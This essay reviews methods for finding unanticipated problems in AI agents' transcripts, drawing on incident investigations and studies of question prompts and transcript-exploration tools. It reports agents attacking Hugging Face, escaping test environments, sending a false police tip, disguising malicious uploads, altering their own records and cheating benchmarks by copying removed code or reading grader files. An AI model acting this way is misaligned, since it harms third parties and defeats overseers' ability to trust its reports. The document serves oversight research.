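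Narrow questions also sometimes produced unexpected findings. One sweep found a means of communication between agents that another sweep, designed to find it, had missed. The investigators did not ask whether agents had altered their own records until the third visit, when they found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts that an earlier sweep for deception had not picked up. Asking several overlapping questions can therefore reveal things they weren't designed to find, including things that other questions missed.

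Some of the assistants' mistakes had nothing to do with choosing what to report. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also observed a habit more relevant to unasked questions: GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent had sent malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the assistant's account didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second assistant to review the case, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was.

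Anthropic's monitor made the same kind of error with Mythos 5. Two companies' models accepted an agent's version of events in separate investigations, so this error is probably common among current assistants. The METR team believe that a sensible person with enough time would not have made most of these errors. They also say they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled them, although they noticed no instance of this.

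### When each case came to light

OpenAI may also have needed someone else to raise the question. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The table lists this case with the Anthropic cases that have known discovery dates.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | Delay | What supplied the question |
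|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days | Probably the victim's disclosure on 16 July |
| Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests | April at the earliest | 24 July | Up to 3 months | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July |
| A fourth break-in during Anthropic's tests | January | August or early September | About 7 months | The job of collecting transcripts for METR |
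| Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | Anthropic's reviews of its tests and internal use |

The delay was shortest for the attack on Hugging Face, the only case in the table in which the victim is known to have noticed the attack and said so publicly. That attack was also by far the largest and noisiest. In the other cases, no complaint reached the developer, and the evidence went unnoticed until a competitor's bad news or an administrative task prompted a question. Ruth's suppliers likewise will not complain about closed orders, because they are getting paid.

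The last row is the least certain. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered the incidents on government and other systems in late September, but the statement doesn't explain what led the company to them. Anthropic was by then looking for unintended behaviour in general, so it may have found them by asking a question without suspecting anything specific. If so, this is the most hopeful case in the table, despite the delay. The US government has since told AI companies that they must notify the parties affected by such incidents, so more complaints and questions may come from outside the companies.

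### Whether people could have found the same things without AI

Supporters of AI search can fairly answer this criticism by pointing to how much the searches achieved. If the 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI averaged three million tokens, they would contain about three billion words, which would take one person around a hundred working years to read. The METR team say that their investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. Anthropic took a day to find three break-ins among 141,006 runs, and no human team could have reviewed 9.2 million transcripts.

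This account is right about the work of answering, but it explains much less well why the incidents stayed hidden, because the delay came before anyone asked the question. At Anthropic, that delay lasted up to seven months, even though the company already had models that could search the evidence. Faster search would have saved a few days.

Some of the most useful steps also needed very little AI. In the first stage of its wide search, Anthropic looked for things like web addresses, and the nearly complete set of transcripts at OpenAI came from a plain text search. Anthropic says it and its partner could have found the problem sooner by testing every route to the internet before the exercises, monitoring the logs during the tests, or reviewing transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. An engineer who tried to open a web page from one of the test machines would probably have found the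 internet connection in minutes.

The better argument for AI search is that people need to think of a question only once. After July, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, and its tests suggest that the monitor would reliably have caught the behaviour in the incidents. The monitor now checks new runs for such attempts without anyone having to remember to look. A company that discloses an incident can also show every other company what to look for, as OpenAI did. Both benefits are greatest for dangers that many organisations share, whereas a flaw in one supermarket's payment software is unlikely to appear in anyone else's incident report.

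Outsiders with broad access may find questions to ask that they couldn't find in a disclosure. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows the organisation to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to hear confidential information from employees. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and Anthropic has said that METR can have as much time as it needs. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company expanded this access in October.

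Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from security firms. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security welcomes outsiders' freedom to ask questions that a company's own teams may not have considered. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs doubts that six researchers can keep up with everything an employee sees, and expects them to spend most of their effort trying. These are brief comments from people who sell security services, but the investigation at OpenAI partly supports Krell's doubt. Three people with AI assistants spent six days on a single incident, knowing the subject in advance, and still left a quarter of their sweeps largely unread.

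## Trials of suggested questions

In Rothe and colleagues' Battleship experiments, people seldom thought of the best questions but ranked them well when someone else supplied them. So one way to help Ruth is to write questions for her and let her choose. If one of them were about order numbers, she would only need to judge whether the subject matters, without having to think of it herself. Researchers have tried versions of this with cancer patients, programmers, people reading up on an unfamiliar topic and users of social media.

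### Where the suggestions come from

Search engines suggest queries that other people have typed, and an assistant could do the same with other overseers' questions. These suggestions would help a new overseer who hasn't yet learned that agents pay some invoices twice. But they can't include a question nobody has asked, and ranking them by popularity hides rare questions. If 200 overseers each ask 20 questions in a month, and only one of those 4,000 questions concerns closed orders, a list of the ten most common will almost certainly leave it out.

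People who know the subject can write the list instead. According to the Italian guidelines *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients*, medical researchers draw up questions for patients to ask by analysing consultations or holding focus groups. The engineer who built the payment software could add a question about closed orders to Ruth's list, because he knows about the loophole. But he can't write a question about a trick he hasn't thought of.

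Software can also generate questions from the structure of the records. Every invoice has a supplier, an amount, a date and an order number, so a program could offer to explain where each one came from. It would offer to explain the order number even if nobody suspected a problem with it. It would miss anything that has no field of its own, such as the notes file an agent read before filling in the invoice.

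Finally, a language model can read the records and write questions about them. It can combine details that no form or expert would, but its questions can cover only what it detects. Someone or something also has to decide which of the questions Ruth sees.

### Question lists for patients

Doctors have for decades tested question prompt lists, which are sheets or booklets of questions that patients receive before a consultation. *Optimizing the design and implementation of question prompt lists* (Ramlakhan, Dhanani and colleagues, 2023) found 57 studies of such lists published between 1988 and 2022. Some lists raise subjects that patients may never have considered. One, for people deciding whether to join a cancer treatment trial, has a heading on possible conflicts of interest.

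*Effectiveness of question prompt list interventions for patients with cancer* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomised trials of lists of suggested questions, with 2,678 patients in total. The lists contained 14 to 112 questions. In the nine trials that counted questions, patients with a list asked 0.24 standard deviations more questions than patients without one. If the counts follow a bell curve, the average patient with a list asked more questions than about 59% of patients without one. The effect is small, and it is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.48 and leaving out any one of six trials changed the conclusion.

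Lists seemed to work better when staff explained them or doctors encouraged patients to use them. The effect in those trials was 0.31 standard deviations, while lists without such instructions had no significant effect. This doesn't prove that the instructions helped, because the two groups of trials may differ in other ways and their results may overlap. But it gives a company some reason to do more than display suggestions beside a chat window. For example, a manager could tell overseers that asking unusual questions is part of their job.

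Lists may affect which questions people ask more than how many. In a 1994 trial by Butow and colleagues, a list did not increase the total number of questions, but 35% of patients who had it asked about their prognosis, compared with 16% of the others. *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation* reports a difference in the same direction in a later trial of 60 patients (67.5% against 45%), but it was not statistically significant. Patients who were also coached in how to ask questions did not ask more than those given only the list.

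Most people with cancer have presumably wondered about their prognosis, so the list probably encouraged them to ask a question they already had in mind. This helps with known unknowns. Such encouragement would help Ruth if she were embarrassed to ask why nobody had fixed the double payments. The trials don't show whether a list also leads people to subjects that are new to them.

Patients who ask more questions don't always learn more. *Communication interventions in adult and pediatric oncology*, a review, summarises a 2004 trial of a package that prepared patients for their consultations. They asked more questions, mainly about prognosis, but their doctors gave them no more of the information the researchers considered critical. The Italian guidelines report more encouraging results for memory, with two of four studies finding that patients recalled more when the doctor had endorsed the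 list of questions.

Han and colleagues found that patients rated the written material as more helpful when it included a list of suggested questions, but were no more satisfied with the consultation or the information they received. Consultations didn't become longer. Anxiety rose by 0.12 standard deviations, a tiny increase that depended on which trials the researchers included.

### Choosing a question about a program

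The Whyline, a tool for finding errors in computer programs, shows that suggested questions can work much better than this. Programmers usually notice a problem, guess its cause and then inspect the code they suspect. Ko and Myers (2004) report in *Designing the Whyline* that half of all errors in their earlier studies came from false assumptions programmers made while trying to fix other errors. The Whyline lets programmers choose a question about what the program did instead of guessing which code to inspect.

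Ko and Myers describe a programmer, Ellen, who is making a Pac-Man game. When the ghost touches Pac, he should shrink, but he doesn't. She presses a "why" button and sees two menus, "why did" and "why didn't". The first lists changes that happened on the screen, and the second lists changes the code could have produced but didn't. She chooses "Why didn't Pac resize?" The tool traces the program backwards and shows her that Pac had eaten the big dot, which stops him from shrinking. The code was working as she had written it, but she had forgotten the rule or missed the event.

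The tool can also correct a question's false assumption. If a programmer asks why a button did nothing, the answer may be that the button worked but its effect was invisible. The "why didn't" menu lets programmers ask why something didn't happen, as 68% of the questions in the researchers' earlier studies did. A list of past events doesn't include things that didn't happen, so the tool has to use the code to build this menu.

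Five people spent 90 minutes building the game with the Whyline, and the researchers compared them with four who had attempted the same task without it in an earlier study. In six matching situations, the tool cut the time needed to find the error by a factor of 7.8. Its users also completed an average of 3.2 of the game's six parts, compared with 2.25 for the others. The groups were tiny and not randomly assigned, and the researchers improved the tool between sessions. The first user found it helpful for none of three questions, and the last user found it helpful for all five.

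A version for Java, a language professional programmers use, had a more demanding test. In that test, 20 master's students spent 30 minutes on each of two real errors from an open-source program, according to LaToza's (2017) slides for a university course. Ko and Myers report in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* that students with the tool succeeded about three times as often as those with a conventional debugger, and about twice as fast. These results are far stronger evidence than a preference survey because they measure whether students found the cause of an error.

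The menus worked well for three reasons. A program has a limited set of outputs, so software can list the possible questions about each one. The record of a run shows exactly which instruction produced which result, so the tool can calculate an answer. Programmers could also see what looked wrong and click on it, which limited the menu to a few relevant questions. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program* (2010) shows how much the original version depended on a simple language with a rigid definition of output.

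A similar menu could help Ruth. If she opened an invoice because the agents had paid it twice, she might see "Why did the agent enter order number 40172?" among the suggested questions. She might choose it out of curiosity, or notice that the number is old. She could do either without having thought of closed orders, but only if she opened one of the affected invoices.

The answer would be less reliable than the Whyline's. A computer can trace a wrong colour to the exact line of code that produced it, but to explain the order number, an assistant would rely partly on the agent's written reasoning, which describes a routine match. The menu could also become very long. Ko and Myers had to redesign theirs because the original covered the whole program and grew too quickly. In slides about the Java version, Ko says that the method shows where the faulty code is but not why it is faulty. Ko also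 calls it infeasible for long runs, and agents' runs can last for days.

### AI agents that ask for the user

A system can also ask the questions itself while the user watches, instead of offering a menu. *Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes Co-STORM, in which AI agents with different outlooks discuss a topic the user chooses. If the topic is software that predicts the shapes of proteins, one agent may act as a geneticist and another as an AI expert. The agents search the web, ask each other questions and answer with citations. The user can interrupt at any point, and a diagram shows the subjects covered so far. At the end, the system can write a report.

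When the experts discussed a topic by themselves, they tended to keep adding detail to the same point. The researchers therefore added a moderator, which asks a new question after two answers in a row. It draws on sources that the experts' searches found but that nobody cited, and ranks them by this score:

score = cos(i, t)^α × (1 − cos(i, q))^(1−α)

Here i is the source, t is the topic and q is the question that led to the source. The function cos measures how close two texts are in meaning, and α, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls the balance between the two parts. A source scores well if it is relevant to the topic but does not answer the question that led to it.

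Suppose Ruth's topic is invoice payments and someone has asked about double payments. A passage about a double payment has a similarity of 0.7 to the topic and 0.9 to the question, so it scores √(0.7 × 0.1), or 0.26. A passage about agents sharing notes on order numbers has similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, so it scores √(0.6 × 0.8), or 0.69. The moderator would therefore ask about the notes, whereas a search would usually put the passage that best fits the question first. But the moderator can ask about the notes only if a search has already found them, and searches for double payments may not.

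Jiang and colleagues first tested Co-STORM on 100 topics, with one AI model acting as the user and another grading the reports. Co-STORM's reports scored 3.05 out of 5 for novelty, against 2.44 for a chatbot that searched the web and answered one question at a time. Removing the moderator lowered report quality more than using only one expert did, which suggests that the moderator's changes of direction matter more than the variety of viewpoints.

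Twenty volunteers then tried Co-STORM. Each researched two topics in the same field, one with Co-STORM and the other with either Google or the chatbot. The researchers dropped one person from the chatbot group whose session left no record. Seven of the ten people who compared Co-STORM with Google preferred it (70%), as did seven of the nine who compared it with the chatbot (78%). If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, at least seven of ten would have picked Co-STORM 17% of the time. At least 14 of all 19 would have done so about 3% of the time, though that figure combines two different comparisons.

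The volunteers also rated serendipity, meaning how far the system led them to useful things they weren't looking for. Co-STORM scored 3.9 out of 5 against Google's 2.7, and 3.8 against the chatbot's 2.8. One participant wrote that Co-STORM "brings up topics that the user may not even think of". But four of the 19 said the chatbot was better at following instructions when they had a clear target.

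The researchers did not test what people had learned or check whether they had missed something important. Satisfaction is an especially poor measure here because people's ratings can't reflect omissions they don't know about. A volunteer who enjoyed ten surprising facts would give a high rating even if the most important fact never came up.

### An assistant that opens the conversation

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026) studies people who are bored with the posts they see but can't say what they would prefer. Xie and Qi, whose email addresses are from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform, measured both what people felt and what they looked at. One of the 12 people they interviewed beforehand said, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of."

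The RED-REC system describes what a person has been browsing. It might report that about 75% of the posts are about food and fashion and that the person tends to pause on travel. It then offers a few options to click, such as more travel or a surprise, asks at most one more question, and gradually mixes new posts into the feed.

In the experiment, 28 people first browsed with an ordinary feed and with a search bar. Then 14 of them used RED-REC, and the other 14 used a chat panel with the same AI model. The panel displayed "How can I help you?" and waited for input. The table gives average results for 15 minutes of browsing posts from 14 categories.

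| | Feed only | Search bar | Chat panel | RED-REC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories viewed | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Share of initially rare categories viewed | 8% | 23% | 19% | 49% |
| Seconds until the first post from a rare category | 412 | 198 | 247 | 89 |
| Rated serendipity, from 1 to 7 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

RED-REC did best on every measure. People rated the chat panel significantly more serendipitous than the search bar, but the logs show that they viewed slightly fewer categories with it and took longer to reach a rare one. Those differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the fair conclusion is that people felt they had discovered more with the chat panel, but there was no sign that they had. An overseer who enjoys talking to her assistant could likewise feel that she is discovering more when she is not.

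The logged results also need some caution because, once a person had chosen a direction, RED-REC replaced 20–30% of the posts at each refresh. The number of categories viewed therefore partly measures what the software showed. People did spend about twice as long on each new post as on the original ones, which suggests real interest, but they used the tool for only one session, while it was still new to them. The study also counted any unfamiliar category as a discovery, whereas Ruth's discoveries have to be important as well as new.

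The result most relevant to overseers may be that half of the chat group, seven people, did not open the panel in the first five minutes, although the experimenters had invited them to use any tool if the posts felt repetitive. Four of them later said they didn't know what to say, and three hadn't noticed the icon. RED-REC's users typed a median of zero characters because they could click instead. Xie and Qi describe this as a change from author to editor. People find it easier to accept or correct a description than to write one.

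An assistant could begin Ruth's day in the same way, by reporting that agents took the order number from the supplier's invoice in 92% of last week's payments and from the software's list of old orders in the other 8%. She would probably ask about the 8%. But the assistant might just as easily break the payments down by currency or by day of the week, and then she would learn nothing about closed orders. What she can discover depends on which breakdown the assistant chooses. That choice was simple in the experiment because the posts came with category labels.

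### Whether suggestions narrow what people ask

A list of suggestions may draw attention away from everything that isn't on it. This happened to the AI investigators who read summaries before questioning a model, and there are signs of it in medicine. Campaigns in several countries encourage patients to ask three standard questions about their options, the benefits and harms of each, and how likely these are. *An Electronic Health Tool to Prepare for the First Orthopedic Consultation* compared these three with questions patients had written themselves. About a quarter of the patients' questions did not fit the standard three, and many of those concerned the patient's present condition, such as how far the disease had progressed. The paper also cites a trial in which breast cancer patients with a ready-made list were less satisfied with the information they received than those with a question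 list.

These findings don't show that suggestions do more harm than good. In *Can consumers learn to ask three questions to improve shared decision making?*, most patients who watched a short waiting-room video about the three questions later asked at least one of them. A designer can reduce the risk by asking Ruth for her own questions before showing her any others. Some of the cancer lists left space for patients to add questions, but patients read the printed ones first.

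In an experiment with 20 programmers, Thomas LaToza and a colleague found that participants formed only about two hypotheses per error, and that having a correct one early strongly predicted success. Wrong hypotheses led them to investigate irrelevant information. A suggestion could therefore save Ruth a whole afternoon if it is good, or waste one if it is bad.

Another objection is that lists favour common topics. The cancer lists mostly cover diagnosis, treatment, symptoms and prognosis, which patients would expect to discuss anyway. A company could avoid this by rotating the questions instead of ranking them. If Ruth reads ten suggestions each morning from a list of 112, she will see every question within 12 working days, including the one that only the engineer thought of, which a list of the ten most popular questions would never show her. But many of the questions would be dull, and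 she might stop reading them before the twelfth day.

The hardest objection is to suggestions that the assistant writes itself. If it accepts the agents' view that matching an invoice to an old order is routine, it won't suggest a question about it. If it does find the practice odd, it could tell her directly, which would be better than hinting with a question. Suggestions are most useful when they come from somewhere else, such as the engineer, another company's incident report or a program that lists every field on an invoice. The assistant then only has to answer the question correctly.

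### How strongly to act on an unexpected finding

Assistants that raise new subjects can also do too much. In *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) argue that a system should act only as strongly as its understanding of the situation justifies, and they call it overreach when a system makes a large commitment despite weak understanding. They would let a system with weak understanding observe, ask or suggest, as long as its actions remain reversible.

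Suppose Ruth's assistant notices the old order numbers but doesn't know whether the supermarket allows them. It could show her three invoices and ask whether she knew about them. Blocking all payments that used old numbers might stop legitimate deliveries, and deleting the method from the agents' notes file might destroy the evidence of how the practice had spread. Kaur and colleagues describe this second danger more generally, warning that decisive action can change a situation so much that nobody can later detect the original mistake.

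The principle allows a fast response if it is easy to undo, such as holding payments for an hour while Ruth looks at them. This matters when harm is spreading quickly, as it was during the attack on Hugging Face, because taking only small steps could allow more damage. Suggestions can also become a burden if there are too many of them. Nine of the 12 people Xie and Qi interviewed preferred an assistant that commented after several minutes of browsing. One said that a comment after every refresh would feel like "someone looking over my shoulder".

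Kaur and colleagues also doubt that existing approaches reach unknown unknowns. In their survey of AI systems that take the initiative, the systems that come closest share the lead with the user and ask clarifying questions, but they give even these only partial credit. Jiang and colleagues claim that Co-STORM can help people discover unknown unknowns. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups use the term differently. Jiang and colleagues mean anything relevant to the user's chosen topic that the user had overlooked, whereas Kaur and colleagues mean a gap in how the task itself has been defined, which the system may share.

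The closed orders are an unknown unknown in both senses. Ruth has overlooked them, and her idea of the task, preventing double payments and delays, doesn't cover them. A system like Co-STORM could deal with the first problem if its searches happened to reach the notes file. To deal with the second, the assistant would have to doubt Ruth's definition of the task. Kaur and colleagues offer no method for this and list it as an open research question, along with how a system could detect that its own understanding is failing. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and its advice about small commitments helps only once the assistant doubts that the payments are routine.

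## Trials of tools that explore records without a question

Someone or something has to pick out order numbers before suggesting a question about them. Another approach is to let software go through all the records first and show Ruth what they contain in a map, a ranked list or a set of short reports. Her first question can then be about something she sees there.

### Sorting every record into groups

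Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to learn what people use Claude for. They designed it partly to find unknown unknowns. Clio reads conversations between people and a chatbot, but the same steps would work on agents' transcripts:

1. Clio records several attributes of each conversation, called facets. Software counts some of them, such as the number of turns. A language model writes others, such as a short answer to "What task is the AI assistant in the conversation asked to perform?"
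2. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm called k-means then chooses a number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. A language model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
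4. Clio gathers the groups, which can number in the thousands, under a few dozen broad headings.
5. Analysts browse the headings or a map, and can colour the groups by another facet, such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. To test its accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations from known categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, against 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio is reliable on broad patterns but gives little evidence about rare events, because it could misplace a dozen unusual conversations in that set and still score 94%.

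Clio has found things that nobody had asked about. In one group of conversations, many accounts were requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated spam accounts, which Anthropic removed. Clio also showed that the company's safety filters were flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful. The spam case resembles the closed orders after they have spread, when each transcript looks routine and only the number of similar ones is unusual.

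Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that something is absent. To protect privacy, its ordinary runs also discard any group with too few accounts or conversations, though Anthropic's safety staff turn this rule off for their own runs.

### Why a summary by size hides twelve transcripts

Suppose that on Tuesday a tool of this kind sorts 10,000 transcripts from Ruth's preparing agents, and the agents have used closed orders in only 12 of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, all transcripts are equally long. In the routine group, agents take only ordinary steps. In every other group, they spend half their steps on ordinary work and half on the activity that distinguishes the group.

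| Group | Transcripts | Distinctiveness (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine matching of invoices to orders | 7,000 | 0.23 |
| Asking suppliers for missing details | 2,000 | 0.78 |
| Converting foreign currency | 950 | 1.32 |
| Rotating scans that arrived upside down | 29 | 3.83 |
| Looking up closed orders | 12 | 4.47 |
| Translating invoices from Welsh | 9 | 4.68 |

A summary by size would show Ruth that 99.5% of the work was routine matching, letters to suppliers and currency conversion. The summary would be accurate, and she would have no reason to read further.

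The last column measures how much a group differs from the whole collection, with a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_x P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the share of the group's steps that are of kind x, and Q(x) is the same share across all 10,000 transcripts. In the closed-orders group, ordinary steps make up 50% of the steps, compared with 85% overall. Searches for closed orders make up the other 50%, compared with 0.06% overall. So D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.85) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.0006) = −0.38 + 4.85 = 4.47.

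This ranking moves the closed orders up to second place, behind the harmless Welsh invoices and ahead of the upside-down scans. The score measures how much a group differs from the rest, not how harmful it is. A real collection might have 60 such small groups. Ruth could read short descriptions of all 60 in an hour or two, but she would have to read about 2,200 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one of the 12.

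Two earlier stages can undo this advantage. If the software makes only a few large groups, the 12 transcripts will probably end up in the routine one. That group of 7,012 would still score 0.23 and stay at the bottom of the list. And if the model that describes the steps writes "matched invoice to existing order" for all 7,012 transcripts, the 12 look the same as the rest, and no ranking can pick them out.

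### Ranking by distinctiveness

*Discovery-Oriented Faceting* (Li, 2026) tested this kind of ranking on documents. The system cuts long texts into 425-word pieces, sorts these into 15 groups with k-means, and ranks the groups by how far their embeddings diverge from the collection's average. For each group, a language model writes four statements about what belongs in it and four about what doesn't. Readers see a typical piece from each group, one from its edge and one in between.

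Li ran it on 201,194 pieces from government reports, laws, patents and books, and compared the five top-ranked groups with the five largest. The two lists shared two groups each for the reports and the laws, and none for the patents or the books. In the books, a theme of political leadership that includes *The Prince* ranked above more common literary themes.

These results are less impressive than they look. Two unrelated rankings of 15 groups would share 1.7 of their top five on average, so an overlap of two is about what chance would produce. For patents and books, the new ranking was identical to a list of the groups from smallest to largest. The invented example has the same order, because large groups make up most of the average and can't differ from it much. For government reports, Li gives a correlation between size and distinctiveness of −0.06 in one place and of −0.73 to −0.90 in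 a check that varied the number of groups, which are hard to reconcile.

Li tested the system with simulated users who merged and hid groups by fixed rules, and says that only user studies can establish whether people act on what the ranking shows them. Sorting 10,000 transcripts into 15 groups would also put an average of 667 in each, which is far too coarse to separate 12 transcripts from the rest.

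### Comparing one set of agents with another

Another way to find what is distinctive is to compare groups that someone has reason to contrast. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, split transcripts into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The software turns the summaries into embeddings, places them on a two-dimensional map, and computes for each point p

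Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{g′≠g} f_g′(p)

K is the number of groups, and f_g(p) measures how densely the actions of group g lie around p. Where Δ is high, one group does something that the others seldom do. The map colours these regions red, and a person can click on a point to read the action.

The tool helped uncover a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code that the testers have removed. It showed a dense red cluster of actions in which one model, MiniMax-M2.5, browsed the project's history. The testers had left the original code there, and the agent was copying it. Zhong and colleagues found this in less than ten minutes, after looking at no more than 12 actions. After the flaw was fixed, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each.

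They also showed an AI judge a similar action from another test, and the judge called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after they gave it the report that described the problem. Hodoscope succeeded without such a hint because its models only had to describe the action differently from other actions, without finding it suspicious. This is encouraging for Ruth, since even an assistant that sees nothing wrong might write "looked up a closed order", which would be enough to separate the 12 transcripts.

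Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would examine before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating:

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random reading | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, the tool did about as well by sampling the busiest regions of the map, so the cheating there was common enough to find without comparing groups. Two of the three authors had helped to create ImpossibleBench and knew how agents cheated on it. Fixed rules were also used to recognise the cheating, so the results apply only to a reviewer who never overlooks it.

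The tool needs two sets of records that differ in a useful way. While the closed orders were spreading, Ruth could find them by comparing this week with last week. A month later, both weeks would contain them and the difference would disappear. Zhong and colleagues add that behaviour confined to a single run may not form a visible cluster.

### Searching for anything that looks wrong

Most tools for reading transcripts start from a description of what to find. In Docent, the user writes a rubric, a language model checks every run against it, and the software sorts the results into groups. For users who don't know precisely what they want, Transluce's manual advises starting with something general, such as "cases of cheating", and refining it after seeing the results.

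Tools that explore records without a question can find things nobody would have named in advance. Transluce's *Introducing Docent* reports that the tool detected missing software packages in a test called InterCode, and that adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. It also found that GPT-4o, after failing repeatedly at one task, had begun to write nonsense about "chestnut facts". Both examples come from Docent's maker. In independent use, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran Docent on agents' logs and found a major bug in the software around the agents in one benchmark, TAU-Bench. Its team checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which shows how many of the flags were correct but not how many problems Docent missed.

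Even a general rubric limits what a tool finds. Zhong and colleagues note that both Docent and Inspect Scout, the transcript tool of the UK's AI Security Institute, are designed for an investigator who has some signal in mind. The newer version described in Transluce's *Docent Agent* investigates a whole collection and cites the runs behind each claim, but the user tells it which failures count as "actionable" and "prevalent". If Ruth searches for cheating, the result depends on whether the model classifies the reuse of a closed order as cheating.

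Scout searches with scanners, small programs that each detect one thing, such as refusals or calls to tools that don't exist. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading some transcripts by hand before building any scanners. In its example, models had scored unexpectedly low on cybersecurity tasks. The researchers read some of the failures and saw agents declining steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals because the models worded them differently, so the researchers wrote a scanner that sorts whole transcripts into four degrees of refusal.

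Dubois and colleagues suggest other ways to catch the unexpected. A scanner can have an "other" category for cases that fit none of its definitions. Reviewers can open runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, or check a sample of the transcripts that a scanner did not flag. METR staff used similar methods to build the *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). They combined human labelling, keyword searches and checks of anomalous scores, and collected 103 examples of agents that had tried to get round a task's rules without being prompted to.

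People can also ask one broad question about every record. In *AgentSpy* (2026), two assessors read condensed reports of agents' runs on 88 tasks and judged whether the agent had done anything unrelated to the task. They flagged 16 tasks. Some agents had explored the computer they were running on, some had contacted irrelevant online services, and some had read the graders' test files. The question can catch many kinds of behavior without listing them, but it would miss the closed orders, since looking up an order number is part of the job.

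Filters at the end of such a process can remove rare findings. *TraceDance* (2026) used AI models to extract possible bad behaviour from 20,000 real work sessions. It then kept only families of behaviour that recurred and could be located in the records, and built tests for 28 of them. This filter is reasonable for making tests, but an overseer who applied it to her own list would remove any event that happened only once.

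### Agents that choose what to investigate

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates its own questions. It first builds a tree of topics from a collection of documents. It works down the tree, choosing the least explored branch at each level, so that it covers many subjects before going deep into any. At the end of a branch, a language model proposes hypotheses, grades them for impact and relevance, and favours those unlike the ones it has already tried. An explorer agent investigates the best one with searches and database queries. When the agent finds something it considers surprising, a separate verifier checks the evidence and either accepts the finding or sends it back with comments. Accepted findings become reports with citations.

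Jia and colleagues built the tree because language models on their own return to the most obvious ideas, as Anthropic's automated investigators did when they stuck to their first guesses. They gave Nomad and two AI research assistants a collection of United Nations and World Health Organization reports. All six of the titles they show from OpenAI's o3-deep-research concern "crises" or a "polycrisis", while Nomad's include "Malaria's Disability Data Gap" and "Shifting Stocks, Strained Seas". The researchers chose these examples, but they also report that Nomad's findings were more diverse over several runs and that its reports were better overall.

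Nomad's main attraction for Ruth is that it can query databases. It can check a hypothesis such as "some payments refer to orders that closed before the invoice arrived" against dates, whatever the agents wrote about it. But Nomad has to propose that hypothesis first, and a model selects which findings are surprising enough to report. Jia and colleagues tested Nomad on published documents rather than agents' records. They measured how trustworthy, well written and varied its reports were, but a system can do well on all three and still miss the most important fact in a collection.

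### Telling people what the agent could not find

A display can also show information about a single run that the user didn't ask for. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, an agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the twelve attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six people who received those answers noticed the estimate.

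In the second study, participants used three designs to judge whether finished answers were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked claims to evidence, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The answers were wrong in two thirds of the tasks. Participants recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design had its own tasks, so the comparison is rough.

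Six of the twelve wanted more help understanding when and why the agent had failed to find something. One ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent "seemed to be unable to find", while the other designs suggested confidence where there was none. Several people also praised the list of assumptions, which showed them choices they had not known the agent was making.

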